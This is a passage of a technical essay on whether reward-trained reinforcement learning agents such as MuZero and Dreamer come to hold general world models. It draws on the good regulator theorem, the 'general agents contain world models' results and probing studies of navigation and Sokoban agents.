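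Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the hidden state need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or match the true state of the world. The agent can learn whatever internal rules make its planning accurate. They call this aim value equivalence, meaning that a series of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. The model may be wrong about everything else or leave it out.

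Dreamer's designers wrote unsupervised learning into the first term of its loss. MuZero uses reward-only training, so if its hidden state turns out to describe the world in general, it does so even though no term in the loss specifically trains it to do so.

### A room with a television

In a simple example, a ceiling camera films a room of 4 by 4 squares. A robot gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a charger in one corner. A television cycles through eight pictures in a fixed order, one per time step. The screen has no effect on the robot or the charger. If all positions and pictures are equally likely, the robot's position contains log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information and the picture another log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

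Dreamer learns about both. If its state left out the screen, the decoder would have to guess among eight pictures, which would add ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, to the loss per frame. Storing the picture removes this extra loss. Because the order is fixed, the model also learns which picture comes next.

MuZero has to learn about the robot's square, because the same movements lead to the charger from one square and into a wall from another. But the reward, the value and the best movement don't depend on which of the eight pictures is on the screen, so a hidden state that contains only the robot's square can predict everything in the loss perfectly. The hidden state may still contain some information about the screen, since the first network processes the whole image, but training does nothing to preserve it.

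Now suppose the television shows the eight pictures in random order. Nobody can predict the next picture, but Dreamer still stores the current one. Storing it reduces the encoder's redrawing error by 2.08 nats and adds a penalty of at most 0.1 × 2.08 ≈ 0.21 nats through *D*′. The larger term, *D*, trains only the guess, so it doesn't penalize the encoder for storing the picture.

A small model trained to predict every pixel may draw the television well but lose track of the robot, which covers far fewer pixels. Ha and Schmidhuber had this problem. Their vision model reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls in *Doom* but failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered in the racing game.

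The advantage appears when the task changes. Suppose the charger now works only while the screen shows a red picture, one of the eight. Dreamer's state already contains the picture, and its model already predicts when the red one will return. Dreamer has to learn one new fact, that reaching the charger is rewarded only on red, and can then practise its timing in imagination. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) further separates the world model from the task's rewards in Dreamer-type agents. During pretraining, those rewards train a separate predictor but cannot change the world model.

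MuZero starts with a hidden state that doesn't distinguish the eight pictures, so if the robot arrives at random times, MuZero can do no better than predict the average reward of 1/8. The reward from each arrival provides at most 0.54 bits of information, the entropy of an event with that probability, and MuZero has to learn from these rewards that the screen matters. It can eventually learn this because the camera image still contains the screen. The old recordings also contain the screen, so an engineer who knew the new rule could calculate new rewards for them and retrain the model without moving the robot.

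Once MuZero has learned the new task well, its model will distinguish all eight pictures, not just red from not red. The value of a square now depends on how long the robot must wait for red, so an accurate model has to track the position in the cycle. It still doesn't need to represent what the pictures look like. Reward can therefore teach a model a lot about the world if many features of the world affect the reward.

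Hafner and colleagues made a similar point in the 2019 paper. They wrote that predicting rewards should in principle be enough to solve a task if the data are plentiful and diverse. But when data are limited, and especially when rewards are rare, learning about observations that correlate with reward is likely to improve the model.

An agent can also learn about its observations without reconstructing them. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that reconstruction requires the model's state to hold all the information in the observations. *MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* both remove the decoder, which does the reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* instead trains the model to predict a representation of the input, much as JEPA does. Such a model would probably learn the pictures on the television that repeats them and ignore those on the television that shows them at random. Unsupervised learning would still be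 part of the design, since people chose what the model predicts.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who expects unsupervised learning to emerge from model-based RL could mean any of three things, and the example of the room with the television helps distinguish them.

The research claim is that researchers who try to build better model-based agents will invent better methods of unsupervised learning along the way, because their agents fail without them. If a robot kept losing track of itself beside the television, for example, its engineers would have a strong reason to find a better objective. In this sense, unsupervised learning can emerge from the field of RL even if engineers build it into every agent.

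Historical evidence would support the claim if methods first devised for agents became standard elsewhere, and count against it if agents mostly used methods from other fields. So far, much of the borrowing has been from other fields. The vision part of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent was a variational autoencoder, an existing method for compressing and generating images. Graves had already used a version of the memory part to generate handwriting. Text prediction, the greatest success of unsupervised learning, did not come from work on model-based agents.

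*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) provides evidence in both directions. Its agent, Dreamer 4, collects diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent's model learns to compress frames by filling in hidden patches, a technique from image research, and to predict them by combining two existing methods for generating data from noise, one designed for sequences and one for speed. This combination produced small errors that built up over long videos, and an agent cannot practise in a model that drifts away from reality. The researchers therefore changed the training target, so that the network predicts the clean representation directly instead of the direction from noise to data. The result, which they call shortcut forcing, is a new unsupervised objective prompted by the needs of an agent. If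 makers of ordinary video generators adopt it, the research claim will have a good example.

The order of training in Dreamer 4 fits the direct view better. Dreamer 4 trains its world model first, on recorded video, most of which does not need a record of the player's actions. It introduces rewards only afterwards, and it keeps the main network fixed in the last stage, when the agent practises inside the world model. The network is also designed so that the part that receives the task can read the world model's predictions but cannot influence them.

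In his 2016 NeurIPS abstract, LeCun also treats predictive models as something model-based RL needs, whereas on the emergence view, work on RL supplies them. The two views are partly compatible, because the agent needs a model to practise in, and the model needs records that only an agent can collect. They disagree about which half of this loop is the hard one, and so about where researchers should start. MuZero also complicates LeCun's claim, since it plans with a model that was never trained to predict observations. It needs a predictive model, but not necessarily one that would count as a solution to unsupervised learning.

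The by-product claim is that training an agent only on reward will give it a general predictive model of its world, even without an objective for learning one. In the first version of the room, this would mean that MuZero's hidden state tracks the television even though the screen doesn't affect reward. The analysis above gives no reason to expect that. The claim is more plausible for an agent trained on thousands of varied tasks, some of which depend on the screen.

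Researchers can test this by looking inside a trained agent. The usual method is a probe, a simple function that tries to read some fact about the world, such as the current picture, from the hidden state. Li and colleagues explain why a successful probe is not enough:

- The fact may already be easy to read from the raw input, in which case the network has not learned it. One check is to run the same probe on a network with random parameters.
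- The training task may force the fact into the network. Li and colleagues call a world model emergent only if it cannot be read just as simply from the output that the network learned to produce. Dreamer's record of the screen fails this test, because the decoder has to draw the screen.
- The network may contain the fact without using it. To find out, researchers change the internal record and see whether the behaviour changes. In the network trained on Amazon reviews, fixing the sentiment unit at one value produced positive text, and fixing it at another produced negative text.

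The choice of fact also matters for the by-product claim. Li and colleagues mention agents that were trained by model-free RL to navigate and developed something like internal maps. A map helps such an agent earn reward, so finding one shows that an agent can learn from reward the facts that reward depends on. Evidence for a general model would have to concern something that did not affect reward during training. A more practical test is to change the task, as with the red picture, and compare the number of attempts the agent needs with the number needed by an agent that starts from scratch. If the reward-trained agent has little or no advantage on tasks that depend on the screen, it did not have a general model. Experiments of this kind on MuZero and Dreamer are the best available evidence on the by-product claim.

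The necessity claim is that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictive model of its world, whether it learned from rewards, from text or through evolution. Experiments on particular agents can make this more or less plausible, but a claim about every possible agent needs a mathematical proof, and several researchers have offered one. A single counterexample would refute the claim. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program never makes a mistake, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

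How much information an agent needs depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. A robot that always reaches the charger is perfect at its original task without any information about the television, but one that can carry out any instruction concerning the room, including "be at the charger when the screen turns red", must in some way keep track of the screen. The wider the range of tasks in the definition, the more information the agent needs, and the closer the claim comes to being true by definition.

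Support for one of the three claims is not always support for the others. If Dreamer 4's new objective spreads to other fields, that would support the research claim but not the by-product claim, because people designed the objective. If the necessity claim is true, the by-product claim follows only for agents that become capable enough by learning from reward alone. Rewards carry little information, which is a reason to doubt that many agents will. A proof of necessity would also give no reason to prefer RL over other methods, because an agent that got its world model from a million hours of video would satisfy the theorem just as well.

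## The argument that a capable agent must learn a world model

The strongest case for the emergence view combines the necessity claim with a claim about what RL can achieve:

1. An agent that is competent at many different goals must contain a predictive model of its world.
2. RL can produce such an agent.
3. When RL succeeds in producing one, it therefore also produces a predictive model.
4. That model provides what people wanted from unsupervised learning.

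If this is right, researchers can concentrate on agents that earn more reward in richer environments, and unsupervised learning will follow. Most of the mathematical work concerns the link between competence and models.

### The good regulator theorem

An early attempt to prove this link came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator, such as an airport's control tower, that responds to events in a system, such as the movements of aircraft. The regulator's action and the state of the system together determine an outcome. They define successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, so that the outcome varies as little as possible.

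Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in a given state of the system. If a regulator takes different actions in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so that regulator is not among the best. A best regulator can therefore use several actions in one state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without doing any worse. Its actions are then a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They conclude that the brain, too, must model its environment.

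The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. A regulator that takes the same action in every state also satisfies the condition, and nobody would say that it models anything. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is also an odd definition of success. A commenter on John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a regulator that cannot reliably keep the streets clean, but can minimise entropy by doing nothing, which ensures that they are always full of garbage. Another commenter replies that "good" only meant good at keeping outcomes regular. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people still debate whether it proves what its title claims.

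Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, and these seem to be counterexamples. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accommodate them by proving a different theorem, that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the agent.

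Wentworth's repair adds the more useful condition that the regulator must choose what information about the system to store before it finds out which of many games it has to play. If every difference in the system would change the best move in at least one game, the regulator has to store everything it can learn about the system. An agent that must be ready for any goal therefore needs more than the habits that would be enough for one fixed goal.

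### Agents that adapt to a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, but for agents that face many changes instead of many games. Their agent makes a single decision in a world of variables that affect one another. Something in that world changes, and the agent knows what changed. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients, so must work out the consequences from existing knowledge.

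Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such worlds, an agent that makes optimal decisions after every change in a broad class must have learned the causal relationships among all the variables that affect its success. If its decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the possible error in this causal model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that a drug would benefit patients by *a* points after one change to the ward and harm them by *b* points after another. If the first change happens with probability *q* and the second happens otherwise, an ideal doctor gives the drug when *qa* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*. If the doctor switches at *q* = 0.25, *a* must be three times *b*. With enough mixtures of such changes, an observer can reconstruct the whole network of causes.

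The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, which is a strong condition. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine success, so it does not apply to a robot that rearranges the kitchen. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this second assumption. But the theorem does not cover variables that have no influence on success, such as the television in the room with the charger.

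### Reading a model from an agent's choices

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that take many actions in a row. It applies when the world has finitely many states, the agent has at least two possible actions, and the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a kitchen where a cup can break for good. The agent must also see the complete state and never choose at random.

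A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the sink eventually, then turn on the tap next", or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

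Under these assumptions, a tester who can only give the agent goals and watch its first action can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose that the kitchen robot's grasp command picks up a cup with probability 0.8, and the tester wants to find this number. The tester offers the robot an either-or goal:

- Raise the arm first, then make ten grasps of which at most *k* succeed.
- Lower the arm first, then make ten grasps of which more than *k* succeed.

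The robot must make all ten grasps whichever way it first moves its arm. It lowers the arm to bet that more than *k* grasps will work, and raises it to bet that *k* or fewer will. When *k* is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, so a perfect robot lowers its arm. When *k* is 8, the chance of at most eight successes is 62%, so it raises its arm. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8 for the chance that a grasp works. A robot with δ = 0.5, whose chance of winning the bet may be as low as half the best possible, could switch at 8 or at 9, so the estimate could also be 0.9.

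A test with *N* grasps has a depth of 2*N* + 1, because the robot has to get into position before each grasp. The error of the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table applies this to the grasp for two robots, one that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every goal and one that achieves at least 10%.

| Goal depth | Grasps | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
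|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.42 | no limit |
| 21 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 2,001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

An agent that is competent only at short goals may therefore have a very rough model, while one that is even slightly competent at every very long goal must have an accurate one. Rare events are an exception. If a grasp knocks the cup onto the floor 1% of the time, the better robot's estimate of that probability can be off by up to 0.03 at depth 21, which is three times the true value. That robot could be competent even if its model left out the possibility of the cup falling.

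Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With the most training and the deepest goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.03, compared with 0.16 for the least training. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked because they did well on average. Each agent already had an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment does not show that a model can arise by itself.

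### Which agents escape, and what later theorems add

An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. If two light switches work equally well, pressing either one is optimal, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. The argument also doesn't cover agents with a single goal, since they need not be competent at any of the tester's goals.

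Several papers from 2026 relax the original assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tests, and allows it to choose at random. Suppose one bet succeeds 80% of the time and the opposite bet 20%. An agent that makes the wrong bet 10% of the time succeeds 74% of the time, a loss of 7.5% relative to the best possible 80%. An agent with a small average loss must therefore rarely make clearly wrong bets, which requires it to distinguish the situations that call for different bets.

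*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. The number of possible goals in the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the tester only needs to have the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. A robot whose grasp works 80% of the time, and which always picks the likelier goal, would choose seven successes in a row (21%) over one failure (20%), but one failure over eight successes in a row (17%). Those two choices alone show that the grasp's probability of success is between 0.797 and 0.812.

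Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state. Strangely, such an agent must know the transition probabilities to do well even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it doesn't need to know the underlying world. Nayebi defines the tests in terms of observations and gets a weaker but more natural result, that the agent must remember whatever it needs to predict what it will observe. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if slowness were penalized, because some of the strategies in the proof move at random until they reach the right state.

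*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. It proves that any imperfect agent that decides only from the current state and its goal falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. A realistic agent is competent only in some places. When an agent shops online, for example, success may depend on a few steps, such as logging in and choosing the right version of a product, and a wrong model of everything else does no harm. Lu and colleagues replace the general guarantee with one for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, it must have an accurate estimate of that transition.

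These results are good evidence that broad competence requires a model, as long as "broad" means competence at goals that test the relevant facts. They establish less about how the agent works internally. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, but not Li and colleagues' stricter definition of a model.

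### Whether reward can produce such an agent

The best-known defence of the idea that RL can produce a generally capable agent is *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb, and deal with other squirrels. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception, memory, motor control and eventually language, because a person might tell it where the mess is. Silver and his co-authors conjecture that a powerful RL agent in a rich enough environment would develop all these abilities.

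Some critics doubted that a single number could express everything an agent should aim for. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that agents with several conflicting objectives need a separate reward for each. Silver and co-authors had already suggested that one number can combine several objectives with different weights. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel, Precup, Singh and others, proved that rewards based only on the current state and action cannot express some tasks.

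For example, a robot may have to keep cups and plates together, on either the left or the right. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for putting the cups on the left and on the right, and *c* and *d* the same for the plates. The two acceptable arrangements earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable arrangements cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. An engineer can get around this by letting the reward depend on what the robot did earlier. These objections show that rewards must be designed more carefully, but they do not refute the hypothesis.

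Richens and Everitt raise the more serious problem that an incentive to learn a causal model does not make learning one possible. An agent that trains in many environments has this incentive because it cannot adapt without a causal model. But if its experience fits two causal models equally well, it cannot work out which is right, even if it would be rewarded for having the right one.

Silver and Sutton developed their position in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect that human data will stop yielding progress and that agents will learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable outcomes in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from people's judgments of the agent's proposals. The agent would also have a world model, which a health assistant might use to predict how recommending a gym would affect a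 user's sleep.

Sutton was more specific about this model in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He described an agent as having four parts: a policy, a way of estimating value, a perception of its current state, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. He said the agent learns this model from everything it senses, and reward is a small though crucial part of what the model predicts. He argued that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel suggested that they could still be a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be about some truth that the agent can check, and that language models have no such truth because they have no goal.

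Sutton also drew on animals, saying that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that evolution prepares much of an animal's brain before birth, and that pretraining on text may be a crude substitute for this. His objection weakens the case from animals that an agent could learn everything from its own experience, but does not show that such an agent is impossible.

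An agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions from all of its sensations without labels or rewards, so this is unsupervised learning as the term has been used in this debate. Sutton agrees with LeCun that most of an agent's knowledge has to come from observation. They disagree mainly about whether to start with the whole agent or with the predictor.

This supports only the modest form of the emergence view, the research claim. It does not support the by-product claim, because Sutton's agent learns its model through a separate process. The argument for the emergence view is easy to misread because "RL" can mean two things. If it means building an agent like Sutton's, RL may well produce a capable agent with a world model, but the designers built in the prediction objective. If it means training on reward alone, the model would be a real by-product, but Sutton's description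 of an agent is not evidence that this method works.

### Whether a model learned for some goals serves others

People wanted unsupervised learning to provide knowledge that an agent could use for tasks nobody had thought of. A model learned from reward provides such knowledge only if the agent's original goals covered enough of the world.

Richens and colleagues are optimistic about this. Their proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals for each transition, not at every possible goal. An agent that has mastered these goals has enough knowledge, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. This is the best theoretical argument for emergence, because training on a limited range of tasks could produce a fully general model.

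However, the set of goals is still large, even if it is small compared with all possible goals. In the room with the television, 16 squares and 8 pictures make 128 states. With four movements there are 128 × 4 × 128 = 65,536 possible transitions, and ten goals for each transition would make about 655,000 goals. A network would probably generalise from far fewer, because moving left has much the same effect whichever picture is on the screen. But some of the goals would have to involve the screen because, as Nayebi puts it, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

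This need not be a defect. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model should capture the properties that matter for its purpose and need not reproduce every detail. But the designers must either know the purposes in advance or choose training goals varied enough to stand in for the unknown ones. Choosing those goals is much like finding one training task that helps with many others, a problem Graves and Ranzato described for unsupervised learning. Training the agent to predict its observations avoids some of this work, since the television is in every frame whether or not a goal involves it.

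The theorems also leave out a large part of what unsupervised learning was supposed to do. In the work of Richens and colleagues, as in Sutton's maze, the agent receives its exact state and does not have to infer it from camera images. Nayebi's results on memory partly address this gap, by showing that an agent must distinguish situations that call for different predictions, but they do not explain how a network would find a good representation of the images.

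### What it costs to get the model from reward

A proof that every capable agent contains a world model would not show how to obtain such an agent. Similarly, everyone who can play a violin concerto has learned where the notes are on the fingerboard, but that doesn't mean playing concertos is a good way to learn this.

The grasping robot shows how learning from rewards can take more data than learning from observations. Suppose it learns only from a reward at the end of each attempt at the either-or goal, and has to find out which first movement is better when *k* is 8. One movement leads to success 62% of the time and the other 38%, so the robot needs about 30 attempts with each, or 600 grasps in total, to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Those 60 rewards settle only that comparison. If the robot instead recorded whether each grasp worked, the same 600 grasps would give it the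 probability that a grasp succeeds to within about three percentage points, and it could then work out the better movement for every value of *k*. A better learning algorithm could get more out of the rewards, but they would still contain less information than the observations, as sparse rewards generally do.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that training an agent to generalise widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. Since such an agent must learn a model either way, they see less reason to prefer model-free methods and more reason to build agents with explicit models, whose designers can work on prediction directly. They do not present the theorem as a reason to rely on reward, and their own test agents learned their models from random behaviour without any reward.

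*Reward Is Enough* likewise gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which it said would depend on the environment and the learning method. Its hypothesis could therefore be true even if reward-only training were far too slow to use. To defend the by-product claim as a practical plan, its supporters need evidence from trained agents that training on reward produces a general model about as efficiently as training to predict observations does.

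## What reward alone teaches, and what an added prediction objective gains

Researchers have tested the by-product claim in two ways. Some trained agents on reward alone and looked inside them for predictions. Others trained the same agent with and without a prediction objective and compared the results. Much of this work predates 2025 and used small networks that each played a single game.

### How a probe works, and what it can miss

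Suppose an agent's hidden state is a list *g* of 32 numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether it records which of eight pictures is on the television. A linear probe has 32 weights for each picture, *w*ₖ, and computes a score

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*,

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The picture with the highest score is the probe's guess. The researcher records thousands of hidden states along with the true picture, fits the weights to some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. With only 8 × 32 = 256 weights, the probe can do little work of its own, so if it guesses well, the hidden state already contained the answer in a simple form.

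The answer may still have been just as easy to read from the raw input. For example, Li and colleagues note that statistics on which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear record of which city is the capital of which country. We would therefore learn little about a network trained on such statistics from a probe that found capitals inside it.

The network may also not use a fact that the probe can read. For example, a robot's hidden state might contain two numbers, *h*₁ for the distance to the charger and *h*₂ for the brightness of the screen, and the network might drive the robot forward whenever 2*h*₁ + 0 × *h*₂ is above 1. A probe can read the brightness perfectly, but changing *h*₂ never changes what the robot does. With a linear probe, researchers can test whether the network uses a fact by adding *w*ₖ to the hidden state, so that it resembles the state for picture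 *k*, and checking whether the behaviour changes. They also need to try a random change of similar size, because almost any disturbance changes behaviour somehow.

A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing. For example, if the network encodes a fact by whether *h*₁ and *h*₂ have the same sign, no weighted sum of the two can recover it.

### Agents that have to guess what they cannot see

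*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) gave agents a reason to predict without training them to do it. Each agent had a small network that took in the previous observation and action and produced a new observation. At every step the agent received the real observation with probability *p*, and otherwise the network's output, without knowing which. Training adjusted the network and the policy together to increase reward in the real environment, and never compared the network's output with the real observation it replaced.

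In one task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The agent still succeeded when *p* was 10%, meaning that it saw the real cart once every ten steps on average. At 5% it succeeded about half the time. To test whether the networks had become models of the cart and pole, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside them, then tried those policies on the real task. The best networks came from agents that had seen only 3 to 5% of observations, and policies trained in them could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. The networks of agents that saw most observations, and so had no need for a model, did not become models.

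Training an agent inside some of these networks worked better than training it inside a network of the same size that had learned to predict the next observation directly. The advantage disappeared when the direct predictor was ten times wider.

The models were accurate only where the agent needed them to be. In one pole-balancing model, the pole came to rest at a slant. An agent can easily keep a nearly upright pole in place if it occasionally sees the real one, so accuracy there earned little extra reward. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model predicted how the view would shift when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved in other directions. In a car-racing game, agents could drive with 70% of the frames hidden. Their models anticipated bends, but tended to leave out the car's forward motion when no bend was in sight.

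The design helped a good deal, because the network's output took the place of an observation, and predicting the observation was an obvious way to make that output useful. But grid-world agents with a less structured network did almost as well with outputs that nobody could interpret as predictions. In the racing game, the researchers had also trained an image compressor on unlabelled frames beforehand, so the agent did not learn to see from reward.

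### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Later work dropped the special slot for predictions. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents' only inputs were the goal's location and how far they had moved and turned since the start. They had a general-purpose memory network with no built-in representation of space, and earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

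The blind agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency was 63%, against 83% for an agent with a depth camera. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

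A linear probe of the agents' memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, although the agents had no collision sensor. To test for a map, the researchers copied the memory of an agent that had finished its trip into a second agent, which then travelled the same route with 85% efficiency. Part of its improvement over the first agent came from its separate training, so a fairer comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory, which were about 13 points less efficient. Memory from an untrained network moved along the same path helped no more than an empty one. The real memory helped equally on the way back, and it let the second agent cut through parts of rooms that the first had never entered. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that an agent can act on the information.

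The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The drawn and real open space overlapped on 32.5% of the area that either covered, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory.

Three further results limit the by-product claim. First, the agents largely forgot where they had been on detours that led nowhere, although most trips included at least one and these detours averaged about 100 steps. Second, agents that trained in one house with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest routes and failed every time in a new house. Mapping appeared only when the variety of houses made memorising useless. Third, the researchers found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. By one measure of the floor plans, the untrained network's memory did better than the trained one's. The researchers suspect that agents learn a map only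 if there is no easier way to get the reward. A camera provides one, because an agent that can see the doorway has less need to remember it.

The result is a problem for the emergence view because reward produced a map when the agent had almost no other information to use, whereas general AI would presumably have rich senses.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward, with no separate world model. Earlier researchers had found that such agents solve more levels if they first stand still for a few steps, as if they were using the time to plan.

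Bush and colleagues probed the agent's network for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Both facts concern the future, so they can't be read directly off the board. Each probe had 160 parameters and used only the part of the network that corresponded to its square. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself.

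The probes' readings, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the readings predicted what it later did more accurately.

They then built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Then they counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentages for each of the network's three layers.

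| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| Agent's own route, random probe | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Route of a box, random probe | 32 | 31 | 4 |

The random probes have some effect, but the trained probes have much more, so the network uses these internal plans. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from waiting.

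This is the best evidence that training on reward can produce prediction in an agent with no world model. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and in one other type of network, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The conditions were favourable because the agent received an exact description of the board instead of a camera image, its network was laid out as a grid like the board, and it practised for 250 million steps. In Sokoban, nearly everything that can change also affects the reward, so an agent that models whatever the reward depends on will model almost the whole game.

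### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero has a world model by design, but its training signals all come from reward. If the by-product claim were right, that model should also be accurate for behaviour the agent does not favour.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. For every possible sequence of a few actions from a given situation, it compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the real game would give. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, which has two actions, looking eight steps ahead gives 2⁸ = 256 sequences. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's errors were. Even for the agent's own behaviour, errors increased with every additional step.

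In both control tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such a model is of limited use for improving a policy, because it can't be used to identify a good plan unless the agent has already partly learned it.

He and colleagues then let the agents search for good actions without guidance from their learned policies. Such a search can succeed with the real rules of the game, but with MuZero's model it worked partly in the pole-balancing task and failed completely in the other two. Normally, MuZero's learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more reliable. He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly helps the network represent values and policies, rather than discover new plans.

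Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder that draws the game from the hidden state, so that they could see what the model predicted. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the drawings matched the real game even over long sequences, with some mistakes. In three Atari games, they became unreliable after about five steps, which is how far MuZero is trained to predict ahead, and small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or vanished. Since the decoder encouraged the network to keep visual detail, a model trained on reward alone would probably do no better. MuZero still played well because its search could compensate for many of the errors.

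MuZero can still be a good design despite these limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can be useful for making decisions even if it reconstructs pixels badly, and that a visually accurate model can miss what matters for reward. But a model that is reliable mainly for what its agent already does is far from the general knowledge people wanted from unsupervised learning.

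### More to learn from each step

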